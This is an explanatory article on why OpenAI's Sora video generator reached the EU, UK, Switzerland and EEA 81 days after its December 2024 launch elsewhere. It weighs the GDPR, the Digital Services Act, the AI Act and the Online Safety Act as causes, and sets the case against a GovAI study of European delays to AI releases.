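# OpenAI's launch of Sora without the EU and UK, December 2024

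## What did OpenAI release, where, and when did Europe get it?

On 9 December 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released Sora to its paying subscribers. Sora turned written descriptions into short videos. The release excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Subscribers in those countries got Sora on 28 February 2025, 81 days later.

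OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 with a page of demonstration clips and a promise of videos up to a minute long. For the next ten months, only invited artists, film-makers and safety testers could use it. The December release, Sora Turbo, was much faster than the February model but made shorter clips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was holding Sora back in Europe to "comply with regulation", but didn't say which regulation. Checking that explanation requires knowing what Sora did with people's videos and data, and which laws applied in which countries.

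### What the product did

Sora was a diffusion model, which made a video by starting with a clip that looked like static and removing the noise over many steps. Users could type a description, or supply a still image to animate or an existing video to extend or alter. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), gives the upper limits as 20 seconds and 1080p resolution (full high definition), in widescreen, vertical or square format.

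OpenAI included Sora at no extra charge in two ChatGPT plans, Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers*, a Plus subscriber could make 50 videos a month at 720p, each up to five seconds long. Only the Pro plan went up to 1080p and 20 seconds, with 500 fast videos a month and unlimited slow ones. OpenAI did not offer Sora on its plans for teams, companies and schools, or to anyone under 18. Demand was so heavy on the first day that OpenAI temporarily stopped opening new Sora accounts, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024), so some subscribers had to wait even in supported countries.

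OpenAI described the training data only in outline. Its *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the launch, lists publicly available material (mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls), non-public material from partners, and feedback from trainers, testers and employees, but does not identify the videos.

Sora's website also had two public feeds, Featured and Recent, which showed subscribers' creations to other users. TechWiser, a consumer-technology site, reported that every video went onto the public Explore page by default unless the user had made it from uploaded media. Subscribers who wanted privacy had to switch off a setting called "Publish to Explore" and then unpublish any earlier videos one at a time. In *Content availability in your own SORA library*, on OpenAI's user forum, someone replying to El wrote only that text-based videos "may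 be shared" to the page.

According to the system card, OpenAI filtered the Explore page more strictly than the rest of the service and let people report videos that seemed to break its rules. It removed videos that did break them, notified the users responsible and gave them a chance to respond. Altman said that moderation would start out "a little conservative", Davies reported for Euronews in *OpenAI releases AI video creator Sora*.

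Subscribers could upload their own images and videos, but most could not upload pictures of real people. OpenAI limited that feature to a small group of early testers because of the risk of deepfakes, meaning fabricated footage of real people, and it rejected all realistic images of minors. The Associated Press wrote that most users could not depict people at all, but the limit OpenAI announced applied only to uploads, and the system card describes how OpenAI's software rewrote text prompts that involved people, for instance by removing the names of public figures. The Decoder reported that only Pro subscribers could animate photos with people in them. That would fit OpenAI's account if all the testers were Pro subscribers, but OpenAI did not say so.

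By default, OpenAI also trained its models on the videos that subscribers made. Subscribers could stop this by switching off a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone", according to PC Tech Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Sora, its text-to-video AI Model*, which cited OpenAI's help page. In the March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI still allowed training on Sora users' content unless they opted out, and warned that changing the setting in ChatGPT did not change the one in Sora. Subscribers who had opted out in ChatGPT therefore had to opt out again in Sora or use the company's privacy portal, which covered both.

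To mark videos as AI-made, OpenAI put a moving, visible watermark on them by default. It also embedded C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and built a search tool to help its staff recognise Sora's output. The watermark was optional for at least some users. Artists in the early testing had complained that it got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download files without it while leaving the metadata in place. PC Tech Magazine, however, listed this as a benefit of the Pro plan. If the option was open to all paying users, it was open to everyone on Sora, since they all paid in some form.

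### Which countries OpenAI left out

According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch post, subscribers could use Sora "everywhere ChatGPT is available" except in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA. That excluded 32 countries, since the EEA consists of the 27 EU members and three other states. ChatGPT was on sale in all 32. Other European countries, such as Albania and Serbia, got Sora on the first day.

MSPoweruser's *Sora, as expected, is not yet available in Europe* wrongly counted Iceland and Liechtenstein among the countries served, although both belong to the EEA. The mistake probably came from OpenAI, whose list of supported countries the article cites. In *Sora is not available in Iceland*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Sora refused access from Iceland even though the country was on the list. OpenAI's announcement of the European launch confirms the error by naming Iceland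 and Liechtenstein among the places getting Sora for the first time.

A subscriber in an excluded country could try to reach Sora through a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. But OpenAI warned that anyone who used Sora from outside the listed countries might have their account banned or suspended, PC Tech Magazine reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* carries a similar warning for the chatbot. A Plus subscriber in Paris or London would presumably have risked losing access to the ChatGPT account they were already paying for.

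The exclusion of Europe applied only to the public product. Broadcast, a British television trade magazine, reported that OpenAI had worked with a select group of people across the continent before Sora launched there. One was Josephine Miller, a British digital artist who used it to make a virtual catwalk video.

### From the European launch to the closure

The dates below come from OpenAI's notices and from *Is Sora Available in the UK in 2026?* (Nikolic, 2026), a guide for British users.

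| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | OpenAI previews Sora with demonstration clips |
| 9 December 2024 | OpenAI releases Sora to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the EEA |
| 28 February 2025 | OpenAI releases Sora in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA |
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI releases the successor, Sora 2, in the US and Canada |
| 13 March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws the original Sora from users in the US |
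| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora altogether |
| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI closes the website and apps in every country |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI closes the API, through which other companies' software could use Sora |

European subscribers seem to have received the same product as everyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU* gives the same plan limits that The Decoder had published in December, which were 50 videos of up to five seconds for Plus and up to 20 seconds at 1080p for Pro. Agence France-Presse reported in The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025) that Plus subscribers could make clips of around 20 seconds. The Decoder's figures are more specific, and the news agency may have mistaken the product's maximum for the Plus limit. In Europe, Plus cost €23 a month and Pro €229, according to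 Thurrott's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generation Model is Now Available in the EU*, and the service was again for adults only. According to Heise's *Storytelling tool* (2025), the German version had a default watermark that users could remove.

Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* also found the EU version in line with what US users already had. These comparisons cover what a subscriber could see, such as features and quotas. They would not detect other changes OpenAI may have made during the 81 days, for example to how it stored data or handled complaints.

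Europe had Sora for just under 14 months. Because Sora 2 never arrived there, Europeans could use the original version for about six weeks after Americans lost it. In March 2026, OpenAI moved its American users to Sora 2 and shut down the original for them. The notice, reproduced on the company's forum as *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, applied only to the United States.

OpenAI gave few reasons for closing Sora. A spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*) that the company was focusing its work as demand for computing power grew, and that the Sora team would switch to simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and that OpenAI preferred to spend its money and chips on business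 products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. CBS News, citing the Wall Street Journal, added that the app was losing popularity. None of these accounts connects the closure with European regulation.

### The five laws

Five laws come up repeatedly in discussions of European AI launches. Four are EU laws and one is British.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It applies to organisations established in the EEA and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The UK kept a near-identical version after it left the EU.

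The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that host or spread what their users post. These services must act on reports of illegal content, explain why they remove material, and publish information about their moderation. The act has applied in full since February 2024 to services offered in the EU, wherever the company is based. Small firms have lighter duties, while platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have much heavier ones.

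The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, puts strict conditions on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and requires disclosure of some AI-generated content. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, including foreign ones, and to organisations that use it there. Its duties take effect in stages, starting in February 2025.

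The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law that binds only "gatekeepers", very large firms that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. At the end of 2024 there were seven, including Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must, for example, let rival products work with some of its own and not rank its own services above competitors'.

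Under the UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, search engines and services where users share content must assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, and protect children from harmful material. The Act covers foreign companies if they target British users or have a significant number of them. The regulator Ofcom enforces it, and the duties to tackle illegal content took effect in March 2025.

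Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA, and none of these five is Swiss law. The country has its own data protection act. The revised version took effect in September 2023 and resembles the GDPR in many respects.

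## Why did OpenAI hold Sora back?

OpenAI never named the law that kept Sora out of Europe. Its most specific explanation, given to a trade publication the day after the launch, was that the EU and UK had additional rules on online safety and content moderation. News outlets suggested the AI Act, the GDPR, the DMA and copyright as reasons, mostly without citing a source. The AI Act's obligations had not yet taken effect in December 2024, and the DMA did not apply to OpenAI.

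### OpenAI's explanations

Altman first spoke about Europe on the launch livestream on 9 December, when he said OpenAI would try its hardest to launch there but didn't have "any timing to share yet", according to Techzine's *ChatGPT lets users generate videos, but not in Europe*. He gave no reason for the delay. On the same livestream, Rohan Sahai, who led the Sora product team, said that OpenAI had "a big target on our back" and wanted to prevent illegal uses, Futurism reported. Sahai was talking about Sora in general and did not connect the remark with Europe. In its launch post, OpenAI promised to expand access "in the coming months".

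In a post on X later that day, quoted by The Peninsula, Altman cited the need to "comply with regulation" as a reason. He also warned that future products might have "delayed launches" in Europe and that "there may be some we just can't offer".

On 10 December, OpenAI told MLex, a news service that covers regulation, that the EU and UK had additional compliance requirements. *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the company cited online safety and content moderation rules. This was the only time OpenAI said what kind of regulation it meant.

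Altman discussed the subject again in Berlin in February 2025, when Sora was still unavailable in Europe. Asked about the AI Act, he promised that OpenAI would comply and said he wanted to launch products in Europe "as quickly as we do in the rest of the world", according to Dawn's *Altman warns regulation may retard AI growth in Europe*. He also warned that regulation would have economic effects.

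When Sora arrived, Heise asked OpenAI about the wait. The company replied that its talks with regulators had taken a little longer, but did not name the regulators. The talks could have been about content moderation, which would fit OpenAI's answer to MLex, or about personal data.

### What the press added

In his post, Altman used the word "regulation". The Decoder reported this as AI regulation, while noting that he had not given the exact reason, and in February it again attributed the delay partly to EU rules on AI. Adding "AI" points readers to the AI Act, but Altman could have meant any of several laws. *Sora AI could be the future of creativity, but Europe must wait*, from the smaller outlet ECA Maastricht, blamed the AI Act specifically.

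Other articles blamed different laws. MSPoweruser's *Sora is finally coming to EU and UK* (2025) stated as fact that the GDPR caused the delay, on the grounds that Sora used videos that might contain personal data. ActuIA blamed the GDPR and the DMA. Srinivasaragavan (2024), in *OpenAI releases Sora, its text-to-video generator*, attributed the delay to copyright and presented this as part of OpenAI's announcement, but the launch post does not mention copyright. None of these articles cites a document or a named person to support its claim about which law was responsible.

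Some reporters were more careful about blaming regulation. Davies wrote only that the exclusion was "possibly due to regulations". Futurism thought the GDPR was a likely reason that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, had earlier been delayed in Europe, and suggested that regulation might be the obstacle again. When Sora reached the EU, Techzine said it was uncertain whether the AI Act had caused the delay.

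### Which laws fit the date and the map?

A law could have been a direct obstacle to Sora's launch only if it would have applied to the product on 9 December 2024. A single law that explains the whole exclusion should also cover all 32 countries that OpenAI left out.

| Law | Would it have bound Sora on 9 December 2024? | Excluded countries covered | Did OpenAI mention its subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
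| AI Act | No, its first duties began in February 2025 | 27 EU members | No |
| DSA | Yes | 27 EU members | Yes, content moderation |
| Online Safety Act | No, the main duties began in March 2025 | UK | Yes, online safety |
| GDPR and its UK and Swiss counterparts | Yes | All 32 | No |
| DMA | No, OpenAI was not a gatekeeper | 27 EU members | No |

EU market rules apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the EEA but not the EU, only after a joint decision adds those rules to the EEA agreement. The GDPR was added in 2018, but the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA had not yet been added in December 2024.

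### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission notes, but its duties followed in stages. On the original timetable, the bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, the duties on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, and the duty to label AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. (The EU has since amended parts of the Act.)

So none of these duties applied when OpenAI launched Sora elsewhere. The bans took effect during the 81-day delay, but none is aimed at video generators. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work. A general video generator also falls outside the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, for which the Act sets its strictest conditions.

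OpenAI may have been preparing for later duties, since it is easier to change a product before launch than afterwards. But Sora reached Europe five months before the duties on general-purpose models began and 17 months before the labelling duty did. OpenAI closed Sora's website and apps before the labelling duty began, and Sora's watermark and metadata already did much of what that duty would require.

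The duties on general-purpose models would probably have been more awkward for OpenAI. They include publishing a summary of the training content, and OpenAI had described Sora's training data only in outline. But the Act gave models already on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. If OpenAI was worried about these duties, it had a reason to launch in the EU before August 2025.

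The same duties were due to apply to the models behind ChatGPT, which stayed on sale in Europe throughout. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the code that helps developers comply with these duties. By then, Europeans had been using Sora for more than four months. Preparing for the AI Act may have taken up some of OpenAI's time, but it doesn't explain well why the company held back Sora and not ChatGPT.

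### The Digital Services Act

The DSA is a much better match for what OpenAI told MLex, because it was already in full effect and deals mainly with content moderation.

How the EU's Digital Services Act applies to a video generator depends on what happens to the videos. Under the Act, a hosting service stores material that its users provide. It becomes an "online platform", with additional duties, if it also spreads that material to the public at the users' request, unless the public part is only a minor feature of another service. The provider of a generator that returned each video privately to the person who asked for it would have a good argument that the service was not a platform. Sora's public feeds made that argument harder for OpenAI, especially as it put many videos there by default.

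Some doubt remains, because the DSA's definition concerns information that users provide, and a Sora video came partly from the user's prompt and partly from OpenAI's model. OpenAI could also have argued that the feeds were a minor feature.

In practice, OpenAI accepted that the DSA covered Sora. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists "Sora 1" among five services in its scope, along with ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, and a developer forum. OpenAI published the report under Article 15 of the DSA, which covers intermediary services generally, and Article 24, which adds requirements for online platforms. The report covers all five services together, so it does not show whether OpenAI considered Sora itself a platform. OpenAI might have cited Article 24 because of the forum or the GPT catalogue.

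The cover letter also describes some of the work involved in a European launch. OpenAI had to handle notices of illegal content, including those from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved to report it. It had to run an internal complaints system and report on disputes that went to outside settlement bodies. In December 2024, people could already report Sora videos, and OpenAI let users respond when it removed their work. OpenAI would still have had to check that these arrangements met the DSA's requirements and start collecting the data for its reports.

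OpenAI already had a DSA reporting system in 2024 that covered ChatGPT, the GPT Store and two forums. Its report for 17 February to 31 December does not list Sora, as expected for a product not yet available in the EU. Since OpenAI could extend this system, a delay of less than three months seems plausible. It is also fair to ask why OpenAI did not finish the work in the ten months between Sora's preview and launch.

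The DSA's heaviest duties, which apply to the largest services, had nothing to do with the delay. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission did not place ChatGPT in that category until August 2026. It did so because of ChatGPT's search function, which now averages about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

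The DSA cannot explain why OpenAI also left out the UK, Switzerland and the three EEA countries outside the EU.

### The Online Safety Act

For the UK, the Online Safety Act is the obvious candidate. On 8 November 2024, a month before Sora's launch, Ofcom explained how the Act would apply to generative AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Under the letter, a site where people can share AI-generated text, images or videos with other users is a "user-to-user service", the Act's term for services that carry users' content. Sora's feeds closely fit this description, and Ofcom said it would regulate AI-generated material in the same way as material made by people.

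But according to the same letter, the duties were "not yet live". They would start when Ofcom published its final guidance and codes on illegal content, which it did on 16 December, a week after OpenAI launched Sora elsewhere. Companies then had until mid-March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, and the duties to reduce that risk also took effect in mid-March. The government was also still bringing other parts of the Act into force. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) dates one set of commencement regulations to 10 December, the day after Sora's launch.

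OpenAI could therefore have launched Sora in the UK in December without breaching these duties. It eventually launched there about two weeks before the March deadline, without waiting for the duties to begin.

OpenAI is more likely to have held Sora back to prepare for the Online Safety Act than for the AI Act. The UK deadline was three months away, and Ofcom had just urged companies to "prepare now". Its letter listed measures from the draft codes, such as naming a person accountable for compliance, having a well-resourced moderation team and providing an easy way to complain. OpenAI may have preferred to arrange these before opening a new video-sharing service to British users. It has since accepted in *The UK Online Safety Act* that it has duties under the law, although the current version dates from July 2026, after Sora had closed.

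### Data protection

The GDPR and its counterparts in the UK and Switzerland are the only laws in the table that cover every excluded country.

Sora raised several data protection questions. Under the GDPR, OpenAI needed a lawful basis to train on subscribers' videos by default. Those videos could show people who had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. The original training data could also include identifiable people.

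Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, had already opened an investigation into Sora on 8 March 2024, three weeks after OpenAI previewed the model, according to the Garante's *Press room*. The regulator wanted to know how OpenAI had trained Sora and what data it had collected. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that it also asked whether the way OpenAI informed users and non-users complied with EU rules. The Garante had not accused OpenAI of breaking the law over Sora. Its list of selected press releases has no later entry about the investigation, so it is unclear how the case ended.

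The Garante finished a separate investigation into ChatGPT on 20 December 2024, during the delay, and fined OpenAI. By then the company had set up its EU headquarters in Ireland, which made the Irish Data Protection Commission its lead regulator under the GDPR, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

The Irish regulator's usual practice helps explain OpenAI's remark about talks. Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, said that OpenAI and other American companies were asking for its views on new AI products, and that Google had agreed to delay and change its Gemini chatbot after such a consultation, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* says that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the regulator reviewed the company's assessment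 of the privacy risks, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users. Neither account mentions Sora.

There are three reasons for caution about the GDPR explanation. First, OpenAI did not mention data protection to MLex. Second, OpenAI restricted uploads of real people everywhere, so it could have offered Europeans the same restricted version from the start. Third, the list of excluded countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because Serbia and Brazil have data protection laws modelled on the GDPR and got Sora on the first day. OpenAI may have worried more about how willing European regulators were to enforce the rules than about the rules themselves.

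### The DMA and copyright

The DMA does not explain the delay, because OpenAI was not one of the seven gatekeepers. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was one, but the DMA applies to the services that the Commission lists for each gatekeeper, and Sora was not listed.

Copyright is harder to rule out. Every excluded country had copyright law, and OpenAI would not identify the videos it had used for training. But OpenAI launched Sora in the United States even though authors and *The New York Times* were already suing it there for copyright infringement over ChatGPT, and it kept selling ChatGPT in Europe. Copyright would explain the decision only if it made Sora riskier in Europe than in the United States, and Srinivasaragavan does not say why it would.

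### Overloaded servers and political pressure

OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity for everyone who wanted Sora. On launch day, Altman wrote "We significantly underestimated demand" and said it would take a while to give everyone access, according to Lokmat Times' *Sora* (2024). Leaving out 32 countries reduced the load. OpenAI later said EU member states were among its top markets for subscribers.

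But OpenAI had announced the exclusion at the launch, before it knew that demand would exceed its forecast. It had also reopened sign-ups by 16 December, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (Crouse, 2024), and Europe waited another 74 days. If OpenAI had only been rationing its servers, it would have had little reason to serve Serbia and exclude Switzerland. At most, the shortage may have left OpenAI in less of a hurry to finish its European preparations.

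The other suggestion is that OpenAI was making a political point. Heise observed that when AI companies withhold products from the EU, it is often unclear whether they have a legal problem or want to put pressure on regulators and the public. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, then wrote within days that it had no plans to leave, as DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* recounts. He gave a similar warning in December 2024 about products that Europe might never get.

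Altman used the delay to criticise European regulation, but this doesn't mean he caused it for that purpose. Keeping Sora from subscribers in some of its best markets hurt OpenAI, and the company launched Sora there 81 days later without any visible concession from lawmakers. Nobody has published an internal document or an employee's account that supports the theory that OpenAI held Sora back to put pressure on lawmakers.

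### The most likely explanation

OpenAI cited online safety and content moderation rules, later said it had been talking to regulators, and eventually reported on Sora under the DSA. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI was adapting Sora's public feeds and complaints procedures to the DSA while also preparing for the Online Safety Act. This would account for 28 of the 32 countries.

That leaves the exclusion of Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to explain. Data protection could have been a second obstacle, which would account for all four. Or OpenAI may have found it simpler to treat the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as one region and launch throughout it at the same time, in which case there need not have been any legal problem in those four countries. The public evidence does not favour either explanation.

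Outsiders often have to infer causes from public sources. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by the research organisation GovAI, inferred the most likely reason for each delay in the same way. For Sora, better evidence probably exists in OpenAI's correspondence with three regulators: Ofcom, the Irish Data Protection Commission, and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that supervises OpenAI's Irish company under the DSA. Those records could show what the talks were about and whether OpenAI changed anything before 28 February.

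## How often do European rules delay AI products?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that the four companies it studied delayed or withheld about one in nine of their language models in the EU and about one in fourteen in the UK between 2018 and 2026. It also found that European regulation, mainly on data protection, seems to have caused most of these cases.

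### GovAI's count

GovAI collected 375 releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released them between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing, as a share of all releases | 11% | 7% |
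| Approximate number of releases | 41 | 26 |
| Late or missing, as a share of Meta's releases | about 26% | about 15% |

The study refers to 68 delays and non-releases in total. That is roughly the sum of the EU and UK numbers, so a model that came late to both markets must count twice. Some models very likely were late in both, because the two markets have near-identical data protection laws. The number of different models could be as low as about 41.

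GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three presumably had no clear main cause.

GovAI's summary does not divide the 56 regulatory cases between the EU and the UK. Regulation would account for delays to between 7% and 8% of EU releases if all 12 of the remaining cases were in the EU, and to the full 11% if none were. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* attributes the whole 11% to data protection rules, which goes further than the study does.

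These percentages count a minor model the same as a major one. To see how often Europeans missed the best model available, GovAI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API from the same day as Americans.

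Delays also became rarer. GovAI suggests that the companies became more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. Some of the newest models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. Anthropic also had to temporarily withdraw Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, because of US export controls. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

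### Data protection and the AI Act

According to GovAI, data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text products. Sora fits this pattern, which makes data protection a somewhat more plausible reason for its delay.

The EU had more delays than the UK even though their laws were similar. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied to language models.

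GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. Figueiredo (2026) reported the study under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, but the AI Act had little time to cause delays. Its duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and enforcement powers were not due to start until August 2026. According to Figueiredo, the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

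The GDPR, by contrast, took effect in May 2018 and so applied throughout the period, which gave it far more opportunity to delay a model. For the same reason, the study has no pre-GDPR period to compare the European figures against.

### How reliable are the figures?

It is harder to establish why a model was late than when it arrived. Public information about a launch decision often comes from the company, which may prefer to blame regulation rather than a shortage of chips or an unfinished product. For Sora, OpenAI's statements and the news reports were not enough to identify the law responsible. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says regulation was the main cause in those 56 cases, but not necessarily the only one. The study received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

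The choice of companies also affects the results. Apple is not among the four, although it has blamed the DMA for two of the best-known European delays. A study without Apple could easily miss the effects of that law.

GovAI's summary does not mention Sora. A study of language models would normally exclude a video generator, although GovAI does discuss models that handle images and video. Counting Sora would add one delay in each market, which would raise the total from 68 to 70 and leave the rates at about 11% and 7%.

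A bigger limitation is that the headline rates count a model that arrived a week late the same as one that never came. They also miss products that launched everywhere on the same day but with fewer features in Europe. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how much Europeans lost, which depends on how long each wait lasted and what people could use in the meantime.

### Seven launches compared

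Individual cases show more clearly how long the waits were. In the table, each wait starts at the first public release in the United States.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Rules that the company or the press blamed | Known role of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Just under four months | GDPR | The Irish regulator said it needed more information |
| Meta AI, 2023 | 18 months | GDPR | The Irish regulator asked Meta to pause training on users' posts |
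| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | About four weeks | AI Act or GDPR | None known |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | About five months | DMA | No ruling before Apple announced the delay |
| Sora, 2024 | 81 days | Online safety and content moderation rules | Talks with OpenAI |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Left out at launch | EU regulation in general | None known |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads, 2026 | No date given at announcement | DMA | The European Commission rejected Apple's proposals |

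According to the think tank CEPA, Věra Jourová, a European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, suggested that companies might bring new technology to Europe a month or two later, or perhaps half a year. Four of the seven waits, including Sora's, fit within her range, but Meta AI's was three times her upper figure.

The seven cases are famous, so they are not a representative sample of AI launches. They are more useful for distinguishing delays where a regulator intervened from delays where a company decided on its own to wait.

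### When regulators stepped in

A regulator's intervention delayed the EU launch of Bard, Google's first chatbot. Google opened Bard in the United States and the UK in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in June. The Irish Data Protection Commission then said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Google waited until July. This was probably the Gemini delay that the Irish commissioner Dale Sunderland described, since Google renamed Bard Gemini in 2024. The UK had almost the same data protection law as the EU but got Bard on the same day as the United States, which supports GovAI's point about enforcement.

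The Irish regulator also contributed to the delay of Meta AI, an assistant built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In June 2024 it asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, and said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being. But Meta AI had been available in the US for about nine months by then, so the request can explain only the second half of the 18-month wait reported in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

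Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant, is a more disputed case. Apple announced it in June 2026 and said that EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. The DMA requires Apple to let rival products work with its devices. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Commission's reading of the law would give any AI assistant access to users' private data and control over their apps without adequate protection. Apple proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

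The Commission described the same proposal as a request for an exemption. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked to be excused for at least 18 months. "That's not an option," he said, because other AI agents would not have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users in the meantime.

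Both sides agree that Apple wanted about 18 months and that the Commission refused. The Commission insisted that rivals get equal access from the start but did not ban Siri AI, and Apple chose not to launch on those terms.

Unlike the Sora delay, this one fits the DMA closely. Apple left out exactly the 27 EU members. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers and on its Vision headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not listed under the DMA. The iPhone and iPad systems are both on the list. (EU users would also miss Siri AI on the Apple Watch, but only because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.)

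This match does not show whether Apple's security concerns are justified. Pixel Envy points out that Macs already let outside software do a great deal, and Apple was willing to offer Siri AI on them. Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that users in China would also have to wait. Apple released the new iPhone and iPad software on 14 September 2026, according to Apple's *Archive*.

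### When companies chose to wait

Apple Intelligence, Apple's earlier set of AI features, reached iPhones in the EU about five months after those in the US. Apple had announced in June 2024 that it would hold some features back from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission had not yet ruled on them, so Apple was acting on its own prediction of what the law would require.

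Meta also said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. These models handle images as well as text, and developers can download and run them themselves. TechRepublic reported that when Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta released it everywhere except Europe. Davies (2024) had written in Euronews that companies generally gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for such decisions, while some experts suspected them of putting pressure on policymakers.

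OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode in the UK in early October 2024 but not in the EU, and it is unclear which law was supposed to be the obstacle. Davies suggested the reason might be the GDPR, while other reports said OpenAI had blamed the AI Act. Those reports cited the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, and a voice assistant might well pick up a speaker's mood. But the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, as Taylor Wessing (2024) noted, and it had not yet taken effect.

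OpenAI announced on 22 October that it would release the feature across the EU, at most about three weeks after the British launch. The AI Act had not changed in the meantime. OpenAI may have settled its doubts by taking legal advice or talking to regulators, or it may have needed the time for something else.

The law can still cause a delay when a company decides for itself to wait. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a firm may sensibly hold a product back before any regulator complains. But outsiders then have little evidence to check the company's explanation against. On the public evidence, Sora falls between the delays that regulators prompted and those that companies chose themselves. OpenAI said it had talked to regulators, but no regulator has said that it objected to the launch.

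### Sora 2

A product can also be missing from Europe because its maker is starting with a few countries. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for making and sharing clips. At first, the app was available only by invitation on iPhones in the United States and Canada.

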